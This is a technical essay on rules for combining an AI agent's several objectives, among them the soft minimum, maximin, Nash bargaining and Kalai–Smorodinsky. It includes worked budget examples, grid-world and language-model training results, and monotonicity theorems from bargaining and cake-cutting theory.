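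None of these methods removes the problem of a value that is hard to raise. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) measures each group's result against the best that any single mix of answers could give it. A group that no answer pleases much then has a low benchmark, so it need not absorb everyone else's resources. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group's benchmark was 8 percent above what it received, compared with 28 percent under a method that ignored groups. But the paper's system can give different users different answers, which isn't possible when one decision applies to everyone.

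A designer can give maximin a similar benchmark for a single decision by dividing each value's score by the best score available for that value. In the satiable budget at R = 1,000,000, B then gets 14 percent of the resources instead of 99.99 percent, and both values reach 86 percent of their best possible scores. The designer has to recalculate the benchmarks whenever the agent's options change, so a new option that the agent doesn't choose can still alter the split.

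## The soft minimum

Maximin gave B 999,862 of a million units in the satiable budget because it counts only the lowest score. The soft minimum also favours low scores, but every score keeps some influence, and the parameter k sets how much:

Sₖ = −(1/k) × ln[(e^(−kv₁) + e^(−kv₂) + … + e^(−kvₙ)) / n]

The soft minimum is a gentler version of maximin while the scores are small. With k fixed, it moves closer to maximin as the scores grow, even though nobody decided that it should.

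### Between the average and the lowest score

When k is close to zero, e^(−kv) is almost 1 − kv, so the bracket is almost 1 minus k times the average score. Its logarithm is almost −k times the average, and dividing by −k leaves the average.

Let m be the lowest of the n scores. No exponential in the bracket exceeds e^(−km), and at least one equals it, so the bracket lies between e^(−km)/n and e^(−km). Sₖ therefore lies between m and m + ln(n)/k, and approaches m as k grows. With k = 1, Sₖ is at most 0.69 above the lowest of two scores, 2.3 above the lowest of ten and 6.9 above the lowest of a thousand. A longer list of scores needs a larger k to guarantee the same closeness to the minimum.

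For small changes, the rule acts like a weighted sum whose weights depend on the current scores. *C-MORAL* (2026), which trains language models to design molecules with several desired properties, gives the weight on score j as

e^(−kvⱼ) / (e^(−kv₁) + … + e^(−kvₙ))

For plan 2, which scored (8, 4), B's weight is 60 percent with k = 0.1 and 98 percent with k = 1. Because the weights adjust, the rule can select the version of plan 2 that scored (8, 3.8), which no fixed weights could select. With k = 0.1, its soft minimum is 5.68, compared with 5.06 for plan 1 and 5.49 for plan 3.

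The soft minimum is differentiable, which also helps with training. Skalse and Abate point out that developers can train an agent on any differentiable rule by calculating how small changes in the agent's policy affect the rule's value, then adjusting the policy to raise it. The soft minimum also works with negative scores. By contrast, *C-MORAL* applies a geometric mean, which ranks options the same way as the equal-weight Nash product, only to scores between 0 and 1.

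Another way to understand k is as a penalty on disagreement between the scores. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, a method for training language models, write each score as the average plus a deviation. If k times each deviation is small, e^y is close to 1 + y + y²/2. The deviations average to zero, so only their squares remain, and

Sₖ ≈ average − (k/2) × variance

Plan 2 has an average of 6 and a variance of 4. With k = 0.1, the approximation gives 5.80, which matches the exact result to two decimal places.

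The approximation is inaccurate when the scores are far apart. Plan 1 scored (12, 1), with an average of 6.5 and a variance of 30.25. With k = 1, the approximation gives −8.6, but the lowest score is 1 and the true soft minimum is 1.69. A designer who used the variance penalty in place of the soft minimum would rank a plan scoring (1, 1) above plan 1, even though plan 1 is better for A and no worse for B. The soft minimum always rises when a score rises, so it ranks plan 1 higher.

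### Larger scores act like a larger k

Suppose every score is multiplied by a positive constant c. The soft minimum becomes

−(1/k) × ln[average of e^(−kcvᵢ)] = c × {−(1/(kc)) × ln[average of e^(−(kc)vᵢ)]}

The part in braces is the soft minimum of the original scores with parameter kc. Multiplying it by c doesn't change which option has the highest value, so multiplying every score by c has the same effect on the choice as multiplying k by c.

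Consider an agent with k = 0.01 and two values, where A always scores twice as much as B. At scores of (10, 5), B's weight is 1.05 times A's, so the agent nearly maximises the average. At (1,000, 500), B's weight is 148 times A's. At (10,000, 5,000), it is about 5 × 10²¹ times A's, and the agent follows maximin almost exactly. In a power mean, the relative weights depend on the ratio of the scores, so they don't change when both scores grow in proportion. Under Nash bargaining with a disagreement point of (0, 0), B's weight is twice A's in all three cases.

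The same exponentials make ordinary weights lose influence as scores grow. Multiplying B's exponential by w has the same effect on the choice as subtracting ln(w)/k from all of B's scores. With k = 1, a weight of 1,000 subtracts 6.9 points, which matters a great deal when scores are around 5 but hardly at all when they are around a million. At that scale, an error in the weights does little damage, but a weight meant to give B priority also has almost no effect.

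Shifting one value's zero point has the reverse effect. If somebody scores B 100 points too low and k = 1, the mistake multiplies B's weight by e¹⁰⁰.

### How much one value can lose

Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2024), in *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion*, illustrate what this hardening means for people. Ana and Ben start with equal incomes, and an opportunity could make Ben richer without limit at Ana's expense. Fleurbaey and Zambrano ask how much Ana could lose before society would be better off refusing it.

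Let both start with a score of y. The soft minimum is indifferent between the old outcome and a new one when the exponentials have the same total:

e^(−ky₁) + e^(−ky₂) = 2e^(−ky)

As Ben's score y₂ grows without limit, e^(−ky₂) approaches zero. That leaves e^(−ky₁) = 2e^(−ky), so Ana's score y₁ is y − ln(2)/k. With k = 1, she can lose at most 0.69 points, however much Ben gains. If a million other people gained instead, the limit would be ln(1,000,001), or 13.8 points.

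A loss of 0.69 points is 69 percent of a score of 1 but only 0.07 percent of a score of 1,000. If Ana's score is below 0.69, she could lose all of it. Fleurbaey and Zambrano consider this lack of protection at low incomes a serious disadvantage because they think poor people deserve proportionally more protection than rich people, and the soft minimum gives them less.

A power mean with order p below zero instead protects a fixed fraction of what each person starts with. With p = −1, Ana never loses more than half, whether she starts with 1 or 1,000. The Nash product and the ordinary sum don't protect any fixed fraction. Under the Nash product, Ana could fall from 10 to 0.001 if Ben rose from 10 to 100,000.

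Economists often describe the strength of such protection with a coefficient of inequality aversion, which equals 1 − p for a power mean. A coefficient of 3 means it is worth taking up to 8 dollars from one person to give 1 dollar to someone half as rich, if the amounts are small compared with their incomes. Fleurbaey and Zambrano cite surveys that found average coefficients of 2.9 among students and 3.27 among residents of Ontario.

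For small transfers, the soft minimum's coefficient is k times the score. With k = 1, the coefficient is 3 at a score of 3 and 1,000 at a score of 1,000. If one person has 20 and another has 10, a small transfer raises the soft minimum as long as the richer person loses less than about 22,000 times what the poorer person gains. To keep the coefficient near the surveyed values, a designer would have to lower k as scores grew.

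### The two budgets

In the linear budget, A scores 2x and B scores R − x. Maximising the soft minimum with k = 1 means minimising e^(−2x) + e^(−(R−x)). At the best split,

2e^(−2x) = e^(−(R−x)), so x = (R + ln 2)/3

When R is below about 0.35, this formula would give A more than the whole budget, so A gets everything. Above that, the rule divides the budget.

| R | A's share | A's score | B's score |
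|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1 | 56% | 1.13 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 36% | 7.13 | 6.44 |
| 100 | 33.6% | 67.1 | 66.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 33.3% | 666,667 | 666,666 |

Once both values receive money, A's score stays 0.69 points ahead of B's. That gap is large when the scores are around 1 but negligible when they are around a million, so A's share approaches the one-third it gets under maximin as the budget grows. With k = 0.01, the same splits occur at budgets 100 times larger. A gets all the money until R is about 35, and its share falls to 56 percent at R = 100.

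If the return on spending grows only for A, A's share of the money first rises and then falls. Suppose R = 1, k = 1 and A scores ax. A's share is then (1 + ln a)/(1 + a). When a is 1, the two values share the money equally. A's share rises to 57 percent when a is about 1.8, because money spent on A now achieves more. It then falls to 30 percent when a is 10 and to 0.4 percent when a is 2,000, because A's score is already high and further gains to it hardly count.

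In the satiable budget, A scores x and B scores 10 ln(1 + y). B's exponential is then (1 + y)^(−10k), and the best split satisfies

x = (10 + 1/k) × ln(1 + y) − ln(10)/k

provided this is positive. Otherwise B gets the whole budget. The table shows B's share for three choices of k.

| R | k = 0.0001 | k = 0.01 | k = 1 | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 73% | 16% | 14% |
| 100 | 9% | 16% | 58% | 59% |
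| 1,000 | 1% | 54% | 93% | 93% |
| 1,000,000 | 89% | 99.87% | 99.985% | 99.986% |

With k = 1, the rule is nearly as one-sided as maximin at R = 1,000,000, giving A 150 units compared with 138 under maximin. A smaller k postpones this result but doesn't prevent it. With k = 0.0001, the rule starts out like an equal-weight sum and cuts B's share from 90 percent to 1 percent as R rises to 1,000. B's share then rises, reaching 89 percent at R = 1,000,000. Someone who tested this agent only on budgets up to 1,000 would conclude that it neglects B and would have no warning of the reversal.

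### A logarithm for gains, an exponential for losses

An agent that hardens too much may ignore valuable opportunities. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, tried to avoid this with a function that treats gains and losses differently. They call it SFELLA, for split-function exp-log loss aversion. It transforms each score x and then adds the results:

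- if x is above zero, the score becomes ln(x + 1);
- otherwise, it becomes 1 − e^(−x).

For gains, this rule is the logarithmic form of Nash bargaining with every disagreement score set at −1. In the linear budget, A gets half the money plus a quarter of a unit once R is above 0.5. Its share therefore falls from 75 percent at R = 1 to 52.5 percent at R = 10, and approaches half as R grows further. In the satiable budget with R = 1,000, B gets 161 units, compared with 163 under Nash bargaining from (0, 0). The rule does not move towards maximin as long as both scores stay positive.

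The gain needed to make up for a loss rises steeply with the size of the loss. If one value drops from 0 to −1, a gain of 4.6 points for another value, also starting at 0, makes up for it. A drop to −2 requires a gain of 594 points, and a drop to −3 requires 194 million. Some gain is always large enough, because the logarithm grows without limit. If the agent used 1 − e^(−x) for gains as well as losses, no gain could make up for a loss of more than 0.69.

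SFELLA therefore depends heavily on where zero is set. If a designer sets B's zero point 3 points too high, the agent treats a harmless score of 0 as a loss and would give up almost anything to avoid it.

*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) applies the same general idea to language models. It criticizes plain sums because many slightly positive rewards can hide a critically low one, and because the agent keeps earning credit for improving rewards that are already satisfactory. Its transformation includes a threshold for the minimum desirable reward.

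### What happened in the grid worlds

Smith and colleagues tested SFELLA in the four grid worlds where they rescaled the rewards for doing a task and for avoiding side effects. In two, the agent delivers bottles and may drop some. Dropped bottles break in one world but not in the other. In the third, Doors, the agent can take a shortcut but should close the doors behind it. In the fourth, Sokoban, it has to move a box out of the way without pushing it into a corner.

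The researchers scored the agent on a separate measure hidden from it, averaged over 5,000 episodes of learning and 100 repetitions. They compared it mainly with a thresholded agent that prioritized avoiding side effects and that its designers had tuned to these rewards.

| Environment | SFELLA | Thresholded agent | Equal-weight sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 6.54 | 1.81 | 1.48 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 27.99 | 27.09 | 28.76 |
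| Doors | 4.38 | 3.87 | −0.47 |
| Sokoban | −10.29 | 10.76 | −14.97 |

During learning, SFELLA scored much higher than the thresholded agent with breakable bottles and much lower in Sokoban. After learning, the best of the new functions and the thresholded agent performed about equally well.

With breakable bottles, SFELLA scored between 5.5 and 6.5 when the task reward was rescaled by factors from 0.01 to 100, while the equal-weight sum scored between 1.4 and 6.0. The logarithm explains much of SFELLA's stability, because multiplying a large gain by 100 adds only about 4.6 to its logarithm.

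The team had also predicted that SFELLA would beat the thresholded agent when the side-effect reward was rescaled, because a threshold suits only one scale. SFELLA did significantly better in six of the 16 combinations of environment and scale and significantly worse in two, with no clear difference in the rest. Multiplying the side-effect reward by 100 cut SFELLA's score in the breakable bottles environment from 6.54 to −3.49, while the equal-weight sum's score rose to 6.05.

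This is expected from the scaling identity, because side effects are losses, and multiplying losses by 100 has the same effect on the exponential as multiplying k by 100. The team later suggested that a threshold may limit the damage from very large rewards, and that SFELLA may be most useful where designers want an agent to behave differently when the stakes are unusually high.

Another test supported the idea that smoothness helps an agent learn. Smith and colleagues rounded the scores before transforming them, which turned the smooth curve into steps. With breakable bottles, rounding the side-effect scores to the nearest whole number lowered SFELLA's result from about 6.6 to 4.1.

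The results also depended on what the agent transformed. In the main experiment, it transformed its estimate of the total future reward from each action. When it instead transformed each reward as it arrived, SFELLA lost its advantage with breakable bottles and did much worse than the thresholded agent in Doors. A single loss of 5 becomes −147 after the transformation, but five separate losses of 1 become −1.7 each, or −8.6 in total. An agent that transforms each reward therefore reacts much more strongly to one large accident than to a steady series of small ones with the same total.

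In a later experiment, the same team gave agents food, drink and gold to collect. Food and drink ran down over time, but gold did not. One agent used a pure exponential, which ranks outcomes the same way as the soft minimum with k = 1. As the researchers raised the value of each visit to the gold from 0.1 to 1.6, this agent visited the gold more often at first and then less often, like A's share in the linear budget. At the highest value, it spent 40 of the last 5,000 steps on gold. SFELLA spent 258 and ended with only slightly less food and drink.

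All these agents had two or three objectives. With many more, an agent might do nothing, as a maximin agent does with a long list of values. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agent ask a human for help when the curved function vetoes an action that a plain sum would choose, and no other usable plan remains. This would work only if such vetoes were rare enough for people to review.

### Training language models on long checklists

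Montero and colleagues at Apple use the soft minimum to address what they call constraint neglect. This happens when a language model's high rewards for easy objectives, such as writing at length, cancel out its failures on strict ones, such as safety or correct formatting.

The method first generates several answers to the same prompt. For each objective, it restates an answer's reward as the number of standard deviations above or below the group's average. The usual next step is to average these standardised rewards, so an answer that scores −3 on formatting and +3 on length gets 0, the same as an answer that scores 0 on both. The soft minimum with k = 1 gives the first answer −2.3 and the second 0.

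The main experiment used 20,000 medical prompts from *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). Each prompt has its own checklist of 5 to 17 criteria, and another language model judges whether an answer meets each one. *Rubrics as Rewards* turned the checklist into a single reward, either by adding weighted criteria or by asking the judge for one overall grade. Montero and colleagues kept the criteria as separate rewards. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters for 300 steps, with 16 answers to each prompt, and raised k steadily from 0.5 to 2.

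They then tested the models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical examples. The table gives each method's best score at any checkpoint, followed by its score at the end of training. These scores come from one run of each method in an earlier version of the paper.

| Model size | Average | Soft minimum | Hard minimum | One overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.192, 0.117 | 0.189, 0.147 | 0.181, 0.124 | 0.154, 0.072 |
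| 7 billion | 0.198, 0.026 | 0.230, 0.204 | 0.191, 0.000 | 0.193, 0.193 |
| 14 billion | 0.215, 0.000 | 0.261, 0.236 | 0.225, 0.190 | 0.234, 0.234 |

The largest differences appear at the end of training, when the average had collapsed at the two larger sizes. Single runs are weak evidence about stability, since a run can collapse by chance. In the October 2026 version, the researchers trained with five random seeds at each size. They report that the soft minimum had higher mean scores than the average, both at the best checkpoint and at the end, and lost less of its performance late in training.

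The 7-billion-parameter model's gains came mostly from its weaker areas. Completeness rose from 11.1 to 15.2 percent and accuracy from 30.0 to 33.3 percent, while communication quality fell from 47.0 to 45.1 percent. The 14-billion-parameter model improved in all five areas.

The single overall grade is a stronger baseline than the average. With a 14-billion-parameter model, it finished at 0.234, almost level with the soft minimum's 0.236. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also attributes failures in checklist training to how developers recombine criteria. Grouping the same criteria into all-or-nothing units recovered a third of the lost quality, and judging the whole list at once recovered nearly 40 percent. Developers may therefore get much of the benefit without a soft minimum.

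The benefits outside medicine were smaller. On graduate-level science questions, the differences between methods were within the margin of error. In a task that gave separate rewards for calling software tools correctly and for correct formatting, models trained with the soft minimum learned the format sooner without losing accuracy.

### Choosing k

The results depended strongly on k. Montero and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter model once at each of 11 settings. A constant k of 5 gave the highest peak score, 0.241, but finished at 0.095. Raising k from 0.5 to 2 gave the best final score, 0.204, while raising it from 1 to 2 gave 0.000. The other nine final scores, including the one for a constant k of 5, were between 0.010 and 0.139.

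Some of this variation may be luck. The researchers also chose the schedule by its HealthBench scores in the 7-billion-parameter run, which makes that run's result look better than it should. They used the same schedule for the other two sizes, so those comparisons are fairer. They suggest a rule of thumb for choosing k that compares the size of the lowest reward with the variance across rewards. It gave a value of about 4.4 in their runs, but they have not tested the rule separately.

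A simpler method also did well. When the researchers multiplied the standardised rewards by fixed priority weights and averaged them, the 7-billion-parameter model finished at 0.213, slightly above its result with the soft minimum. They had to apply the weights after standardising, because doubling a reward beforehand also doubles its standard deviation, and standardising then cancels the weight.

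For the same reason, this method doesn't harden by itself. If every raw reward becomes 100 times as large, the standardised rewards stay the same, so k has the same effect. Montero and colleagues therefore have to raise k on a schedule to make the model more cautious later in training. They want the model to acquire general abilities before the penalty tightens. The schedule depends on the number of training steps, so it offers little evidence about whether a more capable agent needs a higher k.

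### What standardising does to yes-or-no criteria

Standardising can also remove a rule's caution. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) examines a curved function applied to two rewards that are each either 0 or 1. Because each reward has only two possible values, the total still rises by the same amount for each reward earned. Standardising the total then gives exactly the same training signal as a plain sum.

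The soft minimum has a similar limitation with raw yes-or-no scores. Since each exponential can take only two values, an answer that meets four criteria always ranks above one that meets three, whichever criteria they are. Montero and colleagues avoid this by standardising the scores on each criterion before combining them, so the weight of a failure depends on how many other answers failed the same criterion.

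The soft minimum can give priority to avoiding unusual failures, which may not be what a designer wants. Suppose 15 of the 16 answers meet an easy criterion and only one meets a hard criterion. After standardising, the answer that fails the easy criterion scores about −3.9 on it, and each of the 15 that fail the hard one scores about −0.26 on the hard one. With k = 2, the soft minimum gives the easy criterion about 1,400 times as much weight as the hard one in an answer that fails both. Montero and colleagues describe their rule as giving priority to whatever is most difficult for the model, which here would be the hard criterion.

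Their own measurements also support this. In runs of the 3-billion-parameter model, they tracked the criterion that was consistently the weakest. Its relative weight, which would be 1 if all criteria had equal influence, was 1.01 under the soft minimum and 0.92 under the hard minimum, so neither rule gave it much extra weight. Completeness improved with the larger model, which shows that weak areas can still benefit, though probably not through extra weight on the hardest criterion alone.

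### A noisy judge

The researchers used the same criterion to test the effect of an unreliable judge. They reversed the judge's verdicts at random, with five runs for each condition. When each verdict had a 50 percent chance of being reversed, the verdicts were no better than coin tosses. The criterion's weight still rose to 1.19 times an equal share under the soft minimum and 2.10 times under the hard minimum, whereas an average would have kept it at an equal share.

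| Change to the criterion | Soft minimum | Hard minimum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.01 | 0.92 |
| 25% of verdicts reversed | 1.12 | 1.70 |
| 50% of verdicts reversed | 1.19 | 2.10 |
| 25% of passes marked as failures | 1.06 | 1.17 |
| Priority weight of 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.30 |

Both rules therefore gave more influence to a criterion as it became less informative. The soft minimum limited the increase because its result still depended on the other criteria. Designers who know that a judge is unreliable can lower its priority weight after standardising, as the last row shows.

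The noise made no detectable difference to HealthBench scores, which changed by less than 0.01. Each prompt has 5 to 17 criteria, so one bad judge may not matter much. The test also used random errors, which a model cannot learn to exploit. A judge that consistently rewards a particular phrase could do more harm, because the model can learn to use that phrase.

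## What new options do to each value

When the agent in the opening example discovered a fifth plan, the equal-weight sum selected it and B's score fell by half, although all the earlier plans were still available. Such losses give B's supporters a reason to oppose progress. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai (2015), in *Monotonicity and Competitive Equilibrium in Cake-cutting*, point out that people who lose when there is more to share have an incentive to destroy some of it, or at least prevent growth. A new option can also change the agent's choice even if the agent would never take it.

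### A larger set and a lower score

Suppose an agent has three plans that score (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and (1, 0), and it can choose any lottery over them. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), all four main rules select the middle plan.

The agent then finds a fourth plan, which scores (1, 0.7). By mixing it with the first plan, the agent can give A any score x between 0 and 1, while B gets 1 − 0.3x. At x = 0.75, B gets 0.775, so the agent could now raise both scores above their previous levels. The table shows what it does instead under each rule. The last row is for a rule described below.

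| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | (0.75, 0.75) | (1, 0.70) |
| Nash bargaining | (0.75, 0.75) | (1, 0.70) |
| Soft minimum, k = 1 | (0.75, 0.75) | (1, 0.70) |
| Soft minimum, k = 20 | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.82, 0.76) |
| Maximin and leximin | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.77, 0.77) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.77, 0.77) |

Before the discovery, B lost three points for each point A gained beyond 0.75. Now B loses only 0.3. Moving from equal scores of 0.77 to (1, 0.7) raises A's score by 30 percent and lowers B's by 9 percent, so the Nash product rises. The soft minimum sets x = (1 + 1.2/k)/1.3, or 1 if that is lower, so B loses whenever k is below about 14.4.

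B loses only 0.05 here, but under a weighted sum it can lose everything. Suppose each of 100 units of resources can add either 1 point to B or 0.9 to A. Maximizing the equal-weight sum puts every unit into B. If a new technique raises A's return to 1.1 points per unit, every unit goes to A instead, and B falls from 100 to 0.

Nash bargaining limits how much a value can lose when options are added. If each value's units are scaled so that its gain at the Nash solution is 1, the gains from any option in a convex feasible set add up to at most n, the number of values. No gain is negative, so no single gain can exceed n. Each value therefore gets at least 1/n of the highest gain available to it, whatever the units. New options never lower that highest gain, so with two values and a fixed disagreement point, B keeps at least half of its original gain however much the feasible set grows.

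Under Nash bargaining, a value can lose almost half its expected score when the agent gains a new option. Suppose the agent's only plan scores (1, 1) on two values, and it then finds one that scores (100, 0). Nash bargaining picks a lottery between the two plans with expected scores of about (50, 0.505). Maximin stays at (1, 1), and maximizing the sum picks (100, 0).

Under maximin, the lowest score never falls when options are added, because the agent can always repeat its old choice. Under the soft minimum, the lowest score can fall by at most ln(n)/k. Neither guarantee protects a value that starts well above the lowest.

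### Measuring against each value's best

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different rule for two parties. It gives both parties the same fraction of their highest gains, and makes that fraction as large as possible. A party's highest gain is the most it could gain without leaving the other below its disagreement score. In the example above, each value's best score is 1 both before and after the discovery, so the rule equalises the scores. The benchmark version of maximin in the satiable budget, which brought both values to 86 percent of their best scores, is the same rule with a disagreement point of (0, 0).

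Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, sets out the axiom behind it, individual monotonicity. A party must not lose when the feasible set grows and the other party's best score stays the same. Restricted monotonicity, a weaker version that Kıbrıs credits to Roth, requires that neither party lose when the feasible set grows and neither party's best score changes. The example shows that Nash bargaining and the equal-weight sum violate even the weaker version.

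For two parties, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is the only one that satisfies individual monotonicity along with three of Nash's axioms:

- Efficiency: the rule selects a point on the Pareto frontier.
- Symmetry: if the feasible set and the disagreement point treat both parties alike, both get the same score.
- Scale invariance: changing one party's units or zero point doesn't change which option wins.

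The proof starts with any convex feasible set, with units and zero points chosen so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and each party's best score is 1. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule then selects a point with equal scores, (r, r). The lotteries over (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (r, r) form a smaller, symmetric set, so any rule that satisfies the axioms selects (r, r) from it. Enlarging this set to the original one leaves both best scores at 1, so neither party's score may fall. Since (r, r) is on the original frontier, neither party can gain without the other losing. The rule must therefore select (r, r) from the original set too.

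Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, extended the approach to any number of parties by applying leximin to normalised scores.

The protection ends when one party's best score rises. Suppose an agent's only plan scores (1, 1), and it then finds a plan that scores (2, 0). A's best score is now 2, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives A twice as much as B. The agent carries out the new plan with probability 1/3, which gives expected scores of (1.33, 0.67). B loses a third of its score because A's best score rose. Nash bargaining and maximin both stay at (1, 1), so neither Nash bargaining nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule always gives B the higher score.

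### Equal gains in fixed units

A stricter requirement is strong monotonicity, under which no value loses when the feasible set grows, whatever happens to the best scores. Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, characterised the rules that meet it. A proportional solution fixes a ratio between the parties' gains in advance, such as 1 to 1 or 2 to 1, and makes the gains as large as the feasible set allows at that ratio. With a ratio of 1 to 1, it is called the egalitarian rule. Kıbrıs gives the theorem for this case, which is that the egalitarian rule is the only one that satisfies strong monotonicity, symmetry, weak efficiency, and indifference to shifts of the zero points. Weak efficiency means only that no other feasible option is better for every value.

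In *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, Samet and Kalai (1985) showed that, given some other weak axioms, egalitarian solutions are again the only monotonic ones in games where players can form coalitions.

The drawback of the egalitarian rule is that it needs a common unit for payoffs. Kıbrıs imagines the European Union and a candidate country bargaining over a tariff t between 0 and 1. The Union's payoff is 1 − t, the country's is t, and both get 0 if the talks fail. The egalitarian rule, Nash bargaining and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule all choose a tariff of 0.5. Doubling the numbers that represent the Union's payoff doesn't change what the last two rules choose, but the egalitarian rule then sets 2(1 − t) = t and chooses 0.67.

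*Bargaining with nonanonymous disagreement* notes that strong monotonicity and scale invariance conflict in Nash's framework. A dictatorship that always maximises A's score and holds B at its disagreement score avoids the conflict, but in a useless way. Changing the units doesn't affect the outcome, and new options can't lower B's score because B never gets more than its disagreement score.

### Why no rule can avoid both waste and losses

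A rule that never lets a value lose must sometimes waste something, which weak efficiency allows. Suppose one feasible set contains everything up to (1, 2), so that A can have 1 and B can have 2 at the same time, but neither can have more. A rule that wastes nothing must select (1, 2). If a second set contains everything up to (2, 1), the rule must select (2, 1) from it.

A third set can contain both of the others but not (2, 2). For example, each value might get at most 2, and both together at most 3. B needs at least 2 to avoid losing when the options expand from the first set, and A needs at least 2 when they expand from the second. The agent can't give both of them 2, so no rule can satisfy both requirements.

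This argument doesn't assume symmetry, any particular units or any theory of fairness. Leximin fails in the same way. It selects (1, 2) from the first set and (1.5, 1.5) from the third, so B loses half a point. The egalitarian rule avoids this loss by selecting (1, 1) from the first set, even though B could have had a second point without A losing anything.

Feasible sets with such corners are easy to find. Suppose an agent has 100 units of electricity and 20 computer chips. Value A gets one point for each chip that runs, and each chip needs one unit of electricity. Value B gets one point for each unit of electricity allocated to it. Nash bargaining and leximin both run all 20 chips and give B the other 80 units. The agent then acquires 60 more chips. Both rules now run 50 chips and give B 50 units, so B loses 30 points because the agent acquired chips, which don't add to B's score.

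The egalitarian rule would have given B only 20 units at the start and left 60 unused. B's score would have risen to 50 when the chips arrived. B's supporters would have lost nothing, but only because the agent had withheld electricity that nobody else could use.

Chen and Maskin (1999), in *Bargaining, Production, and Monotonicity in Economic Environments*, show that the conflict disappears when there are no such corners. They study two people who divide a stock of goods and then use their shares for production, and they assume that taking a little from either person can always benefit the other. The egalitarian rule then wastes nothing and never makes either person worse off when technology improves. It is the only rule with both properties that also gives equal scores to two people with identical production functions.

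The linear and satiable budgets have no corners of this kind, since any unit taken from one value helps the other. Chen and Maskin note that, for a single good with constant or diminishing returns, a fifty-fifty split also passes all their tests. A designer could therefore promise each value half of the budget, but this ignores the scores and is wasteful when there are several goods or increasing returns. For example, B's half of the chips would be useless to it.

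### When growth means more of the same

The results are more favorable when the agent gains resources but no new ways to use them. Economists call a rule resource-monotonic if nobody loses when there is more to divide. Chun and Thomson found in *Monotonicity properties of bargaining solutions when applied to economics* (1988) that Nash bargaining and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule are resource-monotonic for two people who share one good. With two or more goods, someone can lose under either rule, as the electricity and chips example shows for Nash bargaining.

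When new people arrive but the resources stay the same, Nash bargaining makes all the original people share the burden if there is only one good, but not always if there are more.

Segal-Halevi and Sziklai study the division of a varied resource such as land or broadcasting time, which mathematicians call a cake. They assume additive values, so a piece is worth the same to a person whatever else that person holds. Under this assumption, rules with fixed units can be resource-monotonic even when there are many goods. A rule that maximises the total of a smooth, increasing function of each person's score is resource-monotonic exactly when the function has constant or diminishing returns. This covers the equal-weight sum, Nash bargaining and the soft minimum, which ranks options by the total of −e^(−kv). They prove separately that leximin is also resource-monotonic.

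To see why, suppose the cake grows and Ann loses a slice to Bob, who ends up with more than before. The rule originally gave the slice to Ann, so it added at least as much to the total there as it would have with Bob. Ann now has less, so with constant or diminishing returns the slice adds at least as much for Ann as it did before. Bob now has more, so it adds no more for Bob than it would have before. Giving back enough of the slice to return one of them to their old score therefore can't reduce the total. Repeating this removes all the losses.

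This result doesn't cover the chips, because a chip is worth nothing to A without electricity. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai note that the older counterexamples to resource monotonicity also use goods that people need together.

Normalisation can bring the losses back. In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob each value the whole cake at 18 and get 9. Three others also value it at 18 and get 10 each. A new slice is then added that is worth 18 to each of the three and nothing to Alice or Bob. If the three share it equally, each has 16, but the whole cake is now worth 36 to each of them, so their shares have fallen from 56 percent of its value to 44 percent. Alice and Bob still have 50 percent. Leximin applied to these percentages therefore treats the three as the worst off, even though each has gained 6, and gives them some of Alice and Bob's cake, leaving Alice and Bob with about 8.1 each.

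Nash bargaining gives the same answer with or without this normalisation. Among rules that maximise a total, it is the only one that always determines everyone's score, never leaves anyone worse off when the cake grows, and gives each of n people a piece they value at 1/n of the whole cake or more.

Familiar procedures such as cut-and-choose do worse, because adding resources can lower someone's score. Suppose Alice cuts a riverbank into two parts that she values equally, and Bob, who mainly wants the land around one spot, chooses one. In the paper's example, adding land at the far end moves Alice's cut closer to that spot, and Bob's score falls from about 7.5 to 6.1.

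The guarantee also depends on being able to divide things freely. *Resource-monotonicity and Population-monotonicity in Connected Cake-cutting* (2017) shows that when everyone must receive a single connected piece, no rule can be efficient and resource-monotonic and also give everyone their 1/n.

B's score in the satiable budget isn't additive, because each further unit adds less. In *Share the Gain, Share the Pain?*, Gugl and Leroux (2009) prove a result that covers cases like this. Under a family of rules that includes the sum and Nash bargaining, everyone gains or loses together when production possibilities change, provided that the frontier meets two conditions. It must be possible to convert each person's score separately so that the converted scores add up to a fixed total, and a change in production must affect only that total. In the satiable budget, A's score plus e^(B's score/10)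 − 1 equals R. A larger R changes only the total, so neither value loses. The enlargement example doesn't meet these conditions, because the new plan changed the rate at which B's score could be traded for A's.

Even then, the disagreement point may move. *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* (1987) reports that raising one party's disagreement score raises that party's result under the best-known solutions. Gugl and Leroux therefore separate the effect of a larger feasible set, which everyone shares, from the effect of a new disagreement point, which can help one party and hurt another. Suppose the linear budget grows from 100 to 110 units, and A can now secure 30 units without an agreement. Nash bargaining gives A those 30 units and splits the other 80 evenly, so B's allocation falls from 50 to 40.

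### Options that nobody would choose

The earlier requirement that an unselected option shouldn't reverse the choice is usually called independence of irrelevant alternatives. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version, an agent that loses some options but still has the one it selected should select that option again. All four main rules and leximin meet this condition as long as the units and zero points are fixed.

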